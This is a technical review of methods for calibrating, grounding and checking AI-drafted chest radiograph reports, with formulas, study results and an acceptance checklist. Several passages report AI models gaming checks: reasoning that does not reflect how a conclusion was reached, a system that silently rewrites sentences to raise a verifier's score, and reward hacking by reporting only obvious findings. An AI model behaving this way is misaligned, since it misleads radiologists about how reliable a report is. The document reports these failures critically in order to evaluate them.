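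Their formula for combining the scores would also be wrong for a diagnosis. It uses the harmonic mean, which is 0.79 for 0.9 and 0.7. In the invented case, a 0.9 chance of an opacity and a 0.7 chance of pneumonia if the opacity is real gave an overall probability of 0.64.

A medical version could use real labels. Let *F* be 1 if the opacity is there and 0 if it isn't, and let *D* be 1 if the patient has pneumonia. The assistant states *p*, the probability of the opacity, and *q*, the probability of pneumonia if the opacity is real. A suitable reward, based on ConRad's, would be

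$$R=100\,[F\ln p+(1-F)\ln(1-p)]+100\,F\,[D\ln q+(1-D)\ln(1-q)]$$

The second part counts only when the opacity is real, because *q* makes no claim about other patients. Each part reaches its highest average at the true probability, so the assistant gains nothing by shifting doubt from one number to the other. With true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the average rewards are:

| Stated *p* and *q* | Average reward |
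|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 (the truth) | −87 |
| 0.64 and 0.64 (one number used twice) | −106 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 (the doubts swapped) | −113 |

If the software multiplied the two numbers, a reward for the diagnosis alone couldn't distinguish the first row from the last, because 0.9 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.9.

The labels are the expensive part:

| Number | Label needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Is the opacity there? | Several readers who see the image without the history, or a CT scan from the same day |
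| *q* | Is it pneumonia, given that the opacity is real? | Laboratory results and the patient's later course |
| Probability of pneumonia without an opacity | Did patients with clear radiographs have pneumonia? | Hospital records |

Reference reports can't supply these labels reliably, because the radiologist had read the history before describing the image. There are also fewer labels for *q* than for *p*. If 1,500 drafts report an opacity, 80% of the opacities are real, and half of the patients with real opacities have a settled diagnosis, the developer has 1,500 labels for *p* but only 600 for *q*. As in ConRad, training should adjust only the confidence numbers. Otherwise the assistant could improve its reward by reporting only obvious opacities.

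Even with good labels, the visual score may not depend on the description it is supposed to rate. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested the smaller VL-Calibration model by replacing its description of an image while keeping the image and the rest of the text the same. The model's confidence hardly changed in 82% to 90% of comparisons, up from about 40% before calibration training. Training had lowered the ECE but also made the confidence less responsive to the description, which the ECE does not measure.

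In another test, a program inserted one false detail into a correct description, one error into the reasoning, or a wrong answer at the end. On average, these changes lowered the calibrated model's confidence by only about 5 points out of 100. The benchmarks were mainly mathematical, so the drop may differ for radiographs. A developer can repeat the test by changing "right lower lung" to "left lower lung" in a draft and checking whether *p* falls.

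### Diagnoses computed from named findings

The methods so far are meant to make a model base its conclusion on its findings, but they can't guarantee that it will. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the diagnosis has to depend on the findings, because one component predicts a list of named findings from the image and a second computes the diagnosis from that list alone. If a radiologist rejects a finding, such as an opacity, the software can set it to zero and recalculate the diagnosis.

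The second component learns its rule from examples of each disease. *Diagnosis by Composition* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the rule from published guidelines instead. Its system analyzes liver CT scans. For each of 40 findings, it maps the probability that the finding is present at each point in the scan. Radiologists defined each disease as a set of two to five required findings. The required findings for hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, are low density before contrast, bright enhancement soon after the injection, later fading ("washout") and a visible capsule.

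The system combines the maps with a "soft minimum". If $a_m$ is the probability of finding *m* at one point, the score for the disease at that point is

$$S=\frac{\sum_m a_m e^{-10a_m}}{\sum_m e^{-10a_m}}$$

where the sums cover the required findings. The weights favour the least probable finding. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.20, whereas a simple average would be 0.70. The formula contains nothing learned from data, so a radiologist can trace a low score to the missing finding.

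Hou and colleagues trained their system on 12,487 scans and compared it with a matched one that learned disease names directly. They also removed each disease from the training data in turn to test whether the system could recognize it from its findings. The table gives the area under the curve for detection.

| Test | Composed from findings | Trained on disease names |
|---|---|---|
| All tested diseases in the training data | 0.931 | 0.916 |
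| Hepatocellular carcinoma, unseen | 0.834 | 0.691 |
| Bile duct cancer within the liver, unseen | 0.932 | 0.828 |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia (a benign growth), unseen | 0.801 | 0.532 |
| Hepatoblastoma (a rare cancer), unseen and from another hospital | 0.829 | 0.558 |

Requiring findings therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it helped greatly with unfamiliar diseases. The maps were less precise about location. When the six common diseases were unseen, the average overlap with the true lesion ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

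I would be cautious about calling each map an observation. Reports mentioned only about 1.2 findings per lesion, so the researchers labelled every lesion with all the findings its disease requires, even those the report didn't mention. A carcinoma without a visible capsule was still labelled "enhancing capsule". No other disease on the list requires a capsule, so the model could partly learn to recognize the carcinoma and label it a capsule. These labels have the same flaw as the findings that Lunguage++ infers from a diagnosis. The results for unseen diseases show that the system learned something more general, but a good diagnosis doesn't prove that each finding behind it is correct.

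### When the list of findings is incomplete

Suppose 100 patients have an opacity, 60 from pneumonia and 40 from collapse. Volume loss (a shrunken lung) is visible in 30 of the patients with collapse and 5 of those with pneumonia. If the list of findings includes volume loss, the system can give pneumonia a probability of 14% (5 of 35) when the sign is present and 85% (55 of 65) when it is absent. If the list includes only the opacity, every patient gets 60%, which is well calibrated but doesn't help a clinician tell pneumonia from collapse.

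If a concept bottleneck's list of findings omits lung shrinkage, training its two components together may encode that sign in another finding's score. The first component can lower the opacity score slightly when the lung has shrunk, and the second can learn to predict collapse from the lower score. The diagnosis improves, but "opacity, 0.7" no longer means a 70% chance of an opacity. To prevent this, a developer can train the first component on labels for each finding, then freeze it before training the second to make the diagnosis.

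*Diagnosis by Composition* has no learned second component that could exploit such a signal, but its fixed rule has other drawbacks. Every required finding must be present, so an unusual carcinoma that lacks one gets a low score. The rule also does not account for uncertainty in interpretation. If all the required findings are certain, the score is 1, even if another disease could look the same. For example, its definition of a liver abscess requires only a cystic lesion with a bright rim, so it would score any such lesion highly.

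The formula also omits the patient's history. It ignores the patient's risk of carcinoma, even though one guideline behind the carcinoma definition covers patients already at risk. Omitting the history matters more for pneumonia, where fever and cough are much of the evidence for the diagnosis.

A drafting assistant could use a looser form of the same idea. One step would write the numbered findings and their probabilities from the image. Another would write the impression from those findings and the referral, without access to the image, so its only visual evidence would be findings that a radiologist can read and reject. To catch signs missing from the list, a separate model could diagnose directly from the image, but its answer would stay out of the draft. If it rated collapse as much more likely while the impression favoured pneumonia, the review screen could prompt the radiologist to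 look for a finding the assistant had missed.

### Whether written reasoning shows what the model used

A model that keeps access to the image can write "opacity, therefore pneumonia" and still have reached "pneumonia" some other way. This happens in one of the examples that Chen and colleagues present as a success. In its reasoning, the model writes that a small mass on the left "appears to be consistent with a tumor", then that the lung's appearance is not consistent with one, and then that lung cancer is a concern. None of this appears in the final report, which closely matches the radiologist's, so the report did not come from that reasoning.

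Chen and colleagues' failure case is also less transparent than they suggest. The radiologist described extremely low lung volumes and a heart outline within normal limits. The model reported an enlarged heart and fluid on the right, and diagnosed heart failure. Chen and colleagues place the error in the step from regional findings to diagnosis, and credit the model with correctly identifying overinflated lungs. But overinflation is the opposite of low volume, and the enlarged heart is a false observation, so a reader who trusted the reasoning would look for the mistake in the wrong step.

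Signs of doubt in the reasoning are no better as a guide. Yang and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of the calibrated model's traces, but its confidence did not consistently drop after them. Hiding the entire trace even raised its confidence slightly, though this is weaker evidence because the model still had the image and could have judged the answer from that.

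Written reasoning also may not improve reports. Gundersen (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained matched chest radiograph models with and without explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved both the reports and the models' ability to locate findings, but the reasoning didn't appear to add anything.

Other researchers did better by rewarding the reasoning itself. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that checking both the reasoning and the final report worked substantially better than checking either alone. The program had to check each box together with its finding, because otherwise the model took a shortcut and wrote identical findings for different regions. *CheXPO-v2* (2025) breaks each reasoning step into a disease, a body part and the relation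 between them, and penalizes false or incoherent steps. Such checks can make the stated reasoning more accurate, but the model may still have reached its conclusion another way.

A developer can test whether the model's impression depends on its written findings by editing the findings before the model writes the impression. Suppose 80 drafts list an opacity and conclude "probably pneumonia". The developer stops the model after the findings, changes the opacity sentence to "Lungs clear" and lets it continue with the same image and referral. If 65 drafts still conclude "probably pneumonia", the written finding mattered in about 15. In those 65, the model may have correctly relied on the image instead of the edited text, so the developer repeats the run with the same edit and no image. If only 10 drafts then reach that conclusion, the image was supporting most of the others. If 60 do, the model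 was mostly relying on the fever and cough in the referral.

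## Checking a drafted report sentence by sentence

Tests that edit findings or swap images show how an assistant behaves over many drafts, but a radiologist reading a single draft needs to know which of its sentences to doubt. Software can first check the observations by asking for the image region that supports each one, drafting the report again and consulting a separate model. It can then check whether each conclusion follows from the observations that passed. The observations should be checked first because a diagnosis can follow logically from a misread skin fold and still be wrong.

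### A region for each observation

A grounded report gives coordinates for the part of the image that supports each finding. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (2024) writes such reports. *CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026) used public data to train the open model MedGemma to do the same. The training tasks were finding the region for a given phrase, writing whole reports with bounding boxes, and locating and describing named parts of the anatomy. Training then shifted towards whatever the model did worst.

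The usual score for a box is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that either box covers}}$$

In one example from *RadSight* (2026), the reference box around a pneumothorax runs from 0.58 to 0.75 of the image's width and from 0.22 to 0.34 of its height, an area of 0.0204. The RadSight model's box contains all of it and has an area of 0.0247, so the IoU is 0.0204 / 0.0247 = 0.83. A second model's box, from Hulu-Med, also contains the whole pneumothorax but covers nearly a third of the image, so its IoU is only 0.06. A radiologist who checked only whether the finding was inside the box would accept both. For a finding with several boxes, researchers can merge the predicted boxes into one area and the reference boxes into another before comparing them, as in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026).

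| Task | MAIRA-2, mean IoU | CURE, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Find the region for a given phrase | 0.280 | 0.453 |
| The same, on a dataset that CURE had not trained on | 0.161 | 0.243 |
| Write a whole report with its boxes | 0.256 | 0.265 |

CURE is clearly better at locating what a supplied phrase describes in an image, but the difference on whole reports is small enough that it could be due to chance. General models do even worse. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.05 to 0.24 for seven systems. The best score is slightly higher than the score from placing a box in the centre of every image.

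The score also depends on the finding. *RadPRISM* (2026) gives a mean IoU of 0.455 for an enlarged heart and 0.034 for pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is often a thin rim, so a small shift in the box removes most of the overlap. A hospital should therefore set the required overlap separately for each finding, perhaps based on how closely its own radiologists' boxes agree.

Asking a model for a region can itself produce a false finding. Messina and colleagues asked MAIRA-2 and CURE to locate and describe six body parts, and a language model compared the descriptions with the radiologists' reports. On average, MAIRA-2 reported a false abnormality in 26.5% of cases and CURE in 8.8%. CURE's lower average comes entirely from the clavicles, where the rates were about 60% for MAIRA-2 and 1% for CURE. Over the other four body parts, MAIRA-2 averaged 9.3% and CURE 12.7%. Messina and colleagues suggest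 that MAIRA-2 learned to associate boxes with abnormalities because ordinary grounding data mostly pair the two. The request for a region should therefore allow the answer "no such region", and the developer should test it with false statements as well as true ones.

### Why a correct box does not prove that the model used it

In CURE's format, the model writes the phrase, such as "patchy opacity", before the box coordinates, so the box can't have influenced the wording. The box is a second answer about the same image, but it is still useful because the radiologist has reason to doubt a finding that the model can't locate.

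Putting the box before a sentence doesn't show that the sentence depends on it either. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) prompted a language model to insert boxes into finished reasoning, each just before the sentence about its region. An assistant trained on such text will write the box first, even though the sentences it learned from didn't depend on the boxes. *S-Chain* (2025) reports that models trained with coordinates in the text often mention the right anatomy but attend little to the coordinates.

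RadCarve, the system presented in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first chooses sets of anatomical regions and then writes the text for each set separately. It needs sets rather than single regions because 85% of the sets in the training data contain two or more regions. In one test, a description earned credit only if the model had located every region it concerned with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a plausible sentence attached to the wrong region could not score well.

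Writing the parts separately also removes a source of error in ordinary drafts, where later sentences may depend more on earlier ones than on the radiograph. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing the real image with a blank one made less difference as the model received more of the preceding report. But even RadCarve can't guarantee that a region determined the text written about it, because its generator also receives a summary that the planner built with access to the whole image. A tube in the neck could still influence a sentence about the lung base.

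Some products display a heat map of the model's attention instead of a box. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of 256 patches of a radiograph in turn, recorded how far the answer shifted, and compared the result with the attention map. The correlation was slightly negative for every version of MedGemma they tested (−0.05 to −0.17) and slightly positive on a second dataset (about 0.06). Neither result would justify using the map to decide which part of the image the answer came from.

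Covering the region and drafting again, as in the erasure test described earlier, gives better evidence. But the right region isn't always enough to produce the right answer. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* found that cropping images to the correct region lowered accuracy on questions with fixed answers by 0.9 to 18.0 points, probably because the crop removed useful context.

### Drafting the same report ten times

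If the assistant reports an opacity in one draft and clear lungs in the next, the radiologist should look at that lung. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) turns such disagreement between drafts into an uncertainty score. The method needs only the model's output, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product that allows repeated drafts.

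The software generates ten more reports from the same image. For the whole draft, it computes the GREEN score between the original and each new report, subtracts each score from 1 and averages the results. For a single sentence *s*, it uses RadGraph to extract the terms and their status, such as "opacity, definitely present". If $g(s)$ is the set of terms in the sentence and $g(r_t)$ the set in new report *t*, then

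$$U(s)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac{|g(s)\cap g(r_t)|}{|g(s)|}\right)$$

A score of 0 means that every new report contains all the terms, and 1 means that none contains any.

When Wang and colleagues discarded the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty, the average GREEN score of the remaining reports rose by 10% for one model and 9.2% for another. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise an average of 0.30 to 0.33. Discarding uncertain reports also reduced references to earlier exams that the model had never received. The benefit levelled off at about seven new reports.

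In 82.9% of the first model's reports, the most uncertain sentence also had the least accurate terms. This is far better than chance, which would be about one in six for a six-sentence report with a single worst sentence. But the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1% of reports, so a radiologist can use the score to choose which sentences to read first, but not to decide which to skip.

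The formula can understate disagreement because it counts shared location words as agreement. In the invented case, "patchy opacity in the right lower lung" can be split into about five terms: "patchy", "opacity", "right", "lower" and "lung". Suppose seven of the ten new reports repeat the sentence and three read "the right lower lung is clear". Those three contradict the draft but still match three of the five terms, so the uncertainty is only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Comparing only the finding and its status would give 0.30, the share of reports that contradict the draft.

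The other weakness is that the uncertainty score counts a difference in hedging as a full disagreement. Suppose the draft says "probably pneumonia", and of the ten new reports four say the same, three say "pneumonia" and three don't mention it. RadGraph gives hedged and unhedged pneumonia different labels, so the uncertainty is 0.6. Half of that comes from the three reports that differ from the draft only in the hedge. The software should count disagreement about the disease separately from disagreement about how certain it is.

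Xu (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Large Vision Language Models for Automated Radiology Report Generation*, compared 16 uncertainty scores with six measures of report quality across four models. For several models, the correlations were between 0.4 and 0.6. Correlations of that size account for only 16% to 36% of the variation in quality, though Xu calls them strong. Such scores can put a worklist in a sensible order, but they can't establish that a particular sentence is correct.

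### Errors that every draft repeats

Each new draft starts from the same image vectors, and only the choice of words varies. If the image encoder represents a skin fold as an opacity, all ten drafts may report an opacity, and the uncertainty will be zero. Reporting habits can likewise make stock phrases recur across drafts, which lowers their uncertainty too. The check is weakest for one of the most urgent findings, pneumothorax. Among patients who had one, the correlation between Wang and colleagues' uncertainty score and GREEN was only −0.08, compared with −0.53 overall, which they attribute to how rarely pneumothorax appeared in the training data.

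Rewording the question doesn't reliably show whether a model used the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that the larger of two MedGemma models changed its answers less often when questions were reworded, but its answers also agreed more closely with those it gave without an image. It may have been consistent because it ignored the radiograph.

Challenging the model is worse, because a radiologist who types "are you sure?" may lead the assistant to drop a correct finding. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, asked a model 60 medical exam questions, once with the real image and once with a white rectangle, and then asked whether it was sure. It changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the white one, so keeping an answer was not evidence that the model had seen anything. After repeated challenges, 100 answers to questions it had originally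 answered correctly had changed, 99 of them from right to wrong.

Redrafting the report from slightly cropped or rescaled copies of the image would at least vary the vectors. But a skin fold would still appear in most crops, so the next check should use a different model.

### A separate model for each finding

Researchers have built several kinds of checker, and they differ mainly in the evidence they use.

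| Checker | Evidence | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-grounded fact-checker | The image and one finding from the draft | Real or fake, with a box | Omitted findings |
| RAD-LINTER | The report and a classifier's scores for nine findings | Omission, contradiction or unsuitable hedge | Other findings, and the classifier's own errors |
| Blinded checklist | A list of findings written without seeing the draft | Supported or unsupported | Anything the list leaves out |
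| Process reward model | The image, clinical context and generated sentences | Probability that each sentence is correct | Training labels that come from reference reports |

Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained the first of these on deliberate errors. They made more than 27 million false examples by reversing or moving real findings or replacing them with others. The checker classified findings as real or fake with an accuracy of 90% to 94%, and its boxes had a mean IoU of 0.49 to 0.57.

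The checker's accuracy is hard to interpret because false examples make up 73% to 92% of each of the four datasets with published accuracy figures. If the test sets had the same mix, a program that always answered "fake" would score 73% to 92%. Mahmood and colleagues also report a near-perfect concordance of 0.997 between their error score and one computed from the correct answers. That figure appears to be based on averages for whole report generators, so it doesn't show that the checker can pick out the wrong sentence in one report. A hospital should ask what share of false findings the checker catches and what share of true ones it rejects.

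RAD-LINTER, described in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026), uses two models. An ordinary image classifier scores nine findings, and a small language model, trained for the task, compares the scores with the report. It would flag a report of "no effusion" if the classifier gave fluid a high score. On constructed test pairs, the language model judged 98.5% correctly, against 80.5% for a keyword-matching program. The test measures whether the model reads the report properly, not whether the report is right. Either the classifier or the report may be wrong, so a flag only marks a place for the radiologist to check.

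RAD-LINTER also flags uncertain wording when the classifier's score is high. Cheng and colleagues say this is a convention of their test, not a clinical rule. The flag could be useful for "possible opacity", but it would be a mistake for a diagnosis, because seeing an opacity clearly doesn't establish its cause.

A checker that reads the draft before looking at the image may see what the draft suggests. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having one model fill in a list of 12 findings from the radiograph alone. A second model then used the list, without the image, to judge a report sentence.

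Their results show that checking models differ in how they treat findings missing from the list. When the list didn't mention fluid, one model accepted a correct statement such as "no pleural effusion" 1% of the time and another accepted it 97% of the time. The developer therefore has to require "present", "absent" or "not assessed" for every finding and tell the checker what each one means.

The blinded design isn't accurate enough to use alone. On difficult held-out cases, the checkers still rejected 38% to 56% of the sentences that agreed with the labels. The same checking model did better when it read the sentence first and reasoned about the image. Some errors came from the checking models themselves, since two of them scored only 68.5% and 53.4% even with lists written directly from the labels. On this scale, 0 is no better than ignoring the image and 100 is perfect.

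Some systems revise a report that fails the check without disclosing the change. *CogRad* (2026) scores each sentence with a verifier and rewrites the report, up to twice, if a score falls below a threshold such as 0.5. The rewrite may improve the sentence or only raise its score. The verifier also supplies a training signal, so the model that writes the report has already been trained to score well on it. The review screen should keep the original sentence and its score, and a model that played no part in training should do the final check.

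Several checks help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 drafted opacities are false, redrafting catches half of them, and a separate model catches 60%. If their errors are unrelated, both checks miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 false opacities. If the separate model catches the same 10 as redrafting plus 2 more, both miss 8. Models trained on the same public radiographs probably fall between these two cases.

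### Support for each conclusion

To check a conclusion, software can start with the evidence it cites. Every cited finding must be in the draft, the radiologist must not have rejected it, and every cited symptom must be in the referral. For example, "Probably pneumonia given the fever and cough" fails if the referral mentions only a cough. None of these checks can establish that an opacity is pneumonia.

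A second language model can then assess the inference. It receives all the numbered findings and the referral, but neither the image nor the draft's impression, and gives a probability for each plausible diagnosis. The blinded design comes from Vosoughi and colleagues, who tested it only on findings, so a developer would have to validate it for diagnoses against patients' outcomes.

The model should receive every finding, including those the conclusion doesn't cite. For example, a draft could list both an opacity and a shrunken lung but cite only the opacity to support pneumonia. The citation would be correct, but a model given only the cited finding would lack the best evidence for collapse.

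For the invented case, suppose the second model gives pneumonia 0.65 and atelectasis 0.20. The nearest term to 0.65 on the recommended list is "probably", so the draft's wording passes, but "almost certainly" would fail. The developer should also run the check with the fever and cough removed from the referral. If the second model still gives 0.65, it isn't using the referral, and a pass is only weak evidence that the wording is right.

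Doubt about a finding also limits how confident the conclusion can be. If the opacity has a 0.7 probability of being real, and pneumonia has a 0.1 probability without an opacity, the earlier formula for combining the two doubts gives an overall probability of pneumonia of at most 0.73. A draft that reads "possible opacity, almost certainly pneumonia" is wrong whatever the opacity looks like, unless it includes other evidence for pneumonia.

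### What reference reports leave out

Developers often test drafts and checkers against the radiologist's report instead of the image, so a draft loses marks for a true finding that the radiologist left out. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes an emergency department case in which some AI reports mentioned fluid around both lungs that the radiologist's original report had missed. Those AI reports would have scored lower if the original had been the reference.

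Automated checkers can have the same problem. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025), a program labelled a generated sentence correct only if a sentence in the reference report implied it. The checker therefore learns to give low scores to true findings that radiologists tend not to mention. *HalluCXR* (2026) similarly defines a fabrication as a finding absent from the reference, and its detector compares drafts with labels extracted from reports. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "automated report-label discordance" instead of "hallucination", which is clumsy but accurate because nobody has checked the finding against the image.

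The style of a reference report can change a generated report's score even when the reference's clinical meaning stays the same. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, had a language model rewrite reference reports in 12 ways without changing their clinical meaning. Radiologists found a major discrepancy in only 6 of 480 rewrites. One generated report missed an old lung scar and correctly described the pleura as normal. It scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference and 0 against a rewrite that summarized the normal findings more briefly. On another measure, a model that had scored higher than a second model on one dataset scored lower than it in 6 of the 12 versions.

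A wrong hedge can also go unnoticed, because many label-based scores sort each condition into positive or not positive. A draft can change "possibly pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" without lowering its score if the hedge counts as not positive, or to "pneumonia" if it counts as positive. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* describes the first convention as mainstream and adds a test with more categories to measure uncertainty.

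Even with finer categories, the check still compares one set of words with another. Jeong and colleagues treat "consistent with" and "likely represents" as about equally confident, but in Memorial Sloan Kettering's lexicon, "consistent with" means more than 90% confidence. A hedge that matches the radiologist's wording may also not reflect how often the assistant is correct.

### Separate calibration tables

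A developer should therefore keep one calibration table for observations, scored against the image, and another for conclusions, scored against the patients' later course. The counts here are invented. For observations, readers without the history decide what is correct:

| Wording of the observation | Statements | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 60 | 0.95 | 57 (95%) | 0 |
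| "Possible" | 20 | 0.70 | 16 (80%) | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is (60 × 0 + 20 × 0.10) / 80 = 0.025. For conclusions, laboratory results and follow-up decide:

| Wording of the conclusion | Statements | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 10 | 0.94 | 7 (70%) | 0.24 |
| "Probably" | 20 | 0.75 | 12 (60%) | 0.15 |
| "Possibly" | 10 | 0.50 | 4 (40%) | 0.10 |

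Here the error is (10 × 0.24 + 20 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.10) / 40 = 0.16, more than six times as high. Pooling all 120 statements into three confidence groups (above 0.9, between 0.6 and 0.9, and below 0.6) would have given an error of about 0.04 and hidden this difference.

With only ten cases, seven correct is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. That range excludes 94%, so the developer should stop the assistant from writing "almost certainly" until the developer has more data. The true rate for "probably" could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which includes the intended 75%, so that gap may be due to chance.

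The developer should also find out why conclusions are wrong. Suppose 5 of the 17 wrong conclusions rested on findings that weren't there. In the other 12, the assistant described a real finding but misjudged its cause, so better image reading wouldn't have helped. Negative observations need their own table, because several hundred easy statements such as "no pneumothorax" would make the observations look excellent without showing how accurately the assistant describes opacities.

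### An acceptance checklist for the invented case

The thresholds below are starting points. A hospital should adjust them once its own calibration tables show which checks predict errors. A draft that passes every row is ready for a radiologist, who must still review it before it is sent.

| Part of the draft | Accept it if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole draft | It carries the AI label, and the assistant received every source it cites | Block the draft |
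| "Patchy opacity in the right lower lung" | The assistant marks a region there, at least nine of ten new drafts repeat the finding, and a separate model agrees | Ask the radiologist to read that area before showing the claim |
| "No pneumothorax on this upright radiograph" | A model tested on pneumothorax returns "absent", and the image shows the edges of both lungs | Write "not assessed" |
| "New since the radiograph of 14 March 2026" | The March image is attached, shows the same area and has no opacity there | Delete "new" here and in the impression |
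| "Probably pneumonia given the fever and cough" | The opacity has passed, the referral lists both symptoms, and the second model's probability is closest to "probably" | Choose the hedge that the evidence supports, or remove the diagnosis |
| "Atelectasis is less likely" | The findings list no volume loss, and the second model also ranks it below pneumonia | Rank the diagnoses again |
| "A normal C-reactive protein would make pneumonia less likely" | The patient's record has no result yet | Use the result and reconsider the diagnosis |
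| "A single frontal view may not show which lobe is involved" | The study contains no side view | Check the side view and revise the location |
| Findings the draft doesn't mention | The separate model gives none of them a high score | Show the radiologist the finding and where to look |
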